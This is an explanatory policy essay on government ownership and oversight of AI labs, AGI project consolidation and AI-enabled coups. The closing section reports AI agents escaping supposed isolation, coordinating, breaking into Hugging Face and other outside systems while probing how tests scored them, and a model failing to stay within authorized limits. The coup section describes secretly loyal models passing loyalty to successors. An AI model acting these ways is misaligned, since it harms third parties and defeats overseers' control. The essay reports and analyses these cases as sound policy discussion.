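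Partial government ownership of AI companies also faces practical objections. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the labs, thinks foreigners would stop trusting American AI companies that the US government partly owned. The administration seems untroubled by ownership itself. By June it had stakes in 20 private companies, according to a contested Cato Institute estimate cited in Fortune (2026).

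### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord is one page long and sets no deadlines or penalties, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

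A few days later Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Its report is due around 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other members are Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic; and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The two labs will therefore have to discuss national AI policy with officials who are investigating or blacklisting them.

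The Force has no budget and no authority from Congress, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Congress could rewrite the law behind the Atomic Energy Commission, but it has much less control over a body the president created with an online announcement. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

Voters have already had some effect. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. The new Congress meets in January, a few weeks before the Task Force's report is due. Congress can hold hearings and withhold money, but Trump could veto any law that limited his control.

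### Public ownership and its opponents

Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership because he doesn't trust the people who run the labs. He points to a bill Anthropic is promoting that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman takes this to mean that Anthropic considers any smaller harm acceptable. That seems unfair, because California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, and other laws still apply to smaller harms. His better point is that outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether researchers who predict human extinction are being honest or helping to sell shares.

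Nationalization wouldn't necessarily let the public learn more about the development of superintelligence. A federal project would be classified, which would hide the kind of information journalists can get from a company's lawsuits, share filings and former employees. Public ownership would give citizens a legal claim to control the labs, but they would need information about the labs to exercise it.

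Thierer rejects both full and soft nationalization. Under either, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and he expects firms to compete for political favor instead of customers. He prefers general regulations and broad taxes, according to the R Street Institute. The Anthropic dispute supports his fear of political favoritism, but it also shows that private ownership didn't protect the company from it. His argument is weaker for superintelligence than for ordinary software, because competition protects the public only while customers can switch to a competitor.

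In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier writes that he and Nathan Sanders share the senator's worry about a few billionaires controlling AI but disagree with his plan for a wealth fund. They propose that the government wait until investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic. It could then buy the companies far more cheaply, but some of the best researchers might already have left.

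### The danger of a single project

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mostly because it would concentrate power. Several projects can check each other, and their customers can choose between them. The paper also doubts that merging would reliably slow the race, since a single American project might alarm China into going faster.

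*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, explains how such power could end a democracy. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the government running and police to arrest opponents, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that is openly loyal to him. A few insiders could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass on its loyalty when it helped to build its successor. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI systems that are best at planning, hacking and weapons design.

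This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's case, which relies on the courts, the laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, because those generals can restrain a president only while he needs them.

Supporters of a single project have two good replies. The first is that any of the five labs' chief executives might try to take over, and voters chose none of them, whereas a government can vet its staff and divide authority between people who watch each other. The second is that having several projects is safer only if their capabilities stay close enough for each to resist the others. In November Amodei put the leading American labs only a few months apart, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. If AI sharply speeds up its own development, even that gap could become too wide, and one lab could gain all the power that critics fear a merged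 project would have.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers, whether labs or governments, publish the rules their models follow, train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. A model that can refuse its commander is the best protection against an AI-enabled coup, but the Washington ruling makes this protection harder to adopt because a government could now call the refusal a supply chain risk. In principle, a model could accept all lawful orders and refuse the rest. In a crisis, though, either the model or its commander would have to decide what was lawful, and a mistake by either could be disastrous.

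### Whether the labs can align any system

These arguments assume that someone can make a superintelligence follow the values they choose. A democratically governed AI would still be quite bad if it were technically misaligned, as one reader commented on the forum post *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously*.

The labs' record in 2026 gives little reason for confidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack another company and OpenAI had published careful rules for its models' behavior two years earlier. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to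 find out how the test was scoring them.

In September OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is partly good news, because the tests found the problem and the company held back a valuable product. But OpenAI couldn't yet ensure that a system well short of superintelligence would stay within authorized limits, which is much easier to define and test than alignment with democratic values.

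Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. On 30 November Amodei postponed the company's next big training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He proposed waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successor, and asked governments to restrict training or release when a model's abilities get ahead of its safeguards.

None of this shows that the government would do better. It has no alignment method of its own, and a federal project would inherit the same models and most of the same researchers. The government could give the researchers more time, since it wouldn't depend on sales, but a president who started the project to beat China might be no more patient than an investor.
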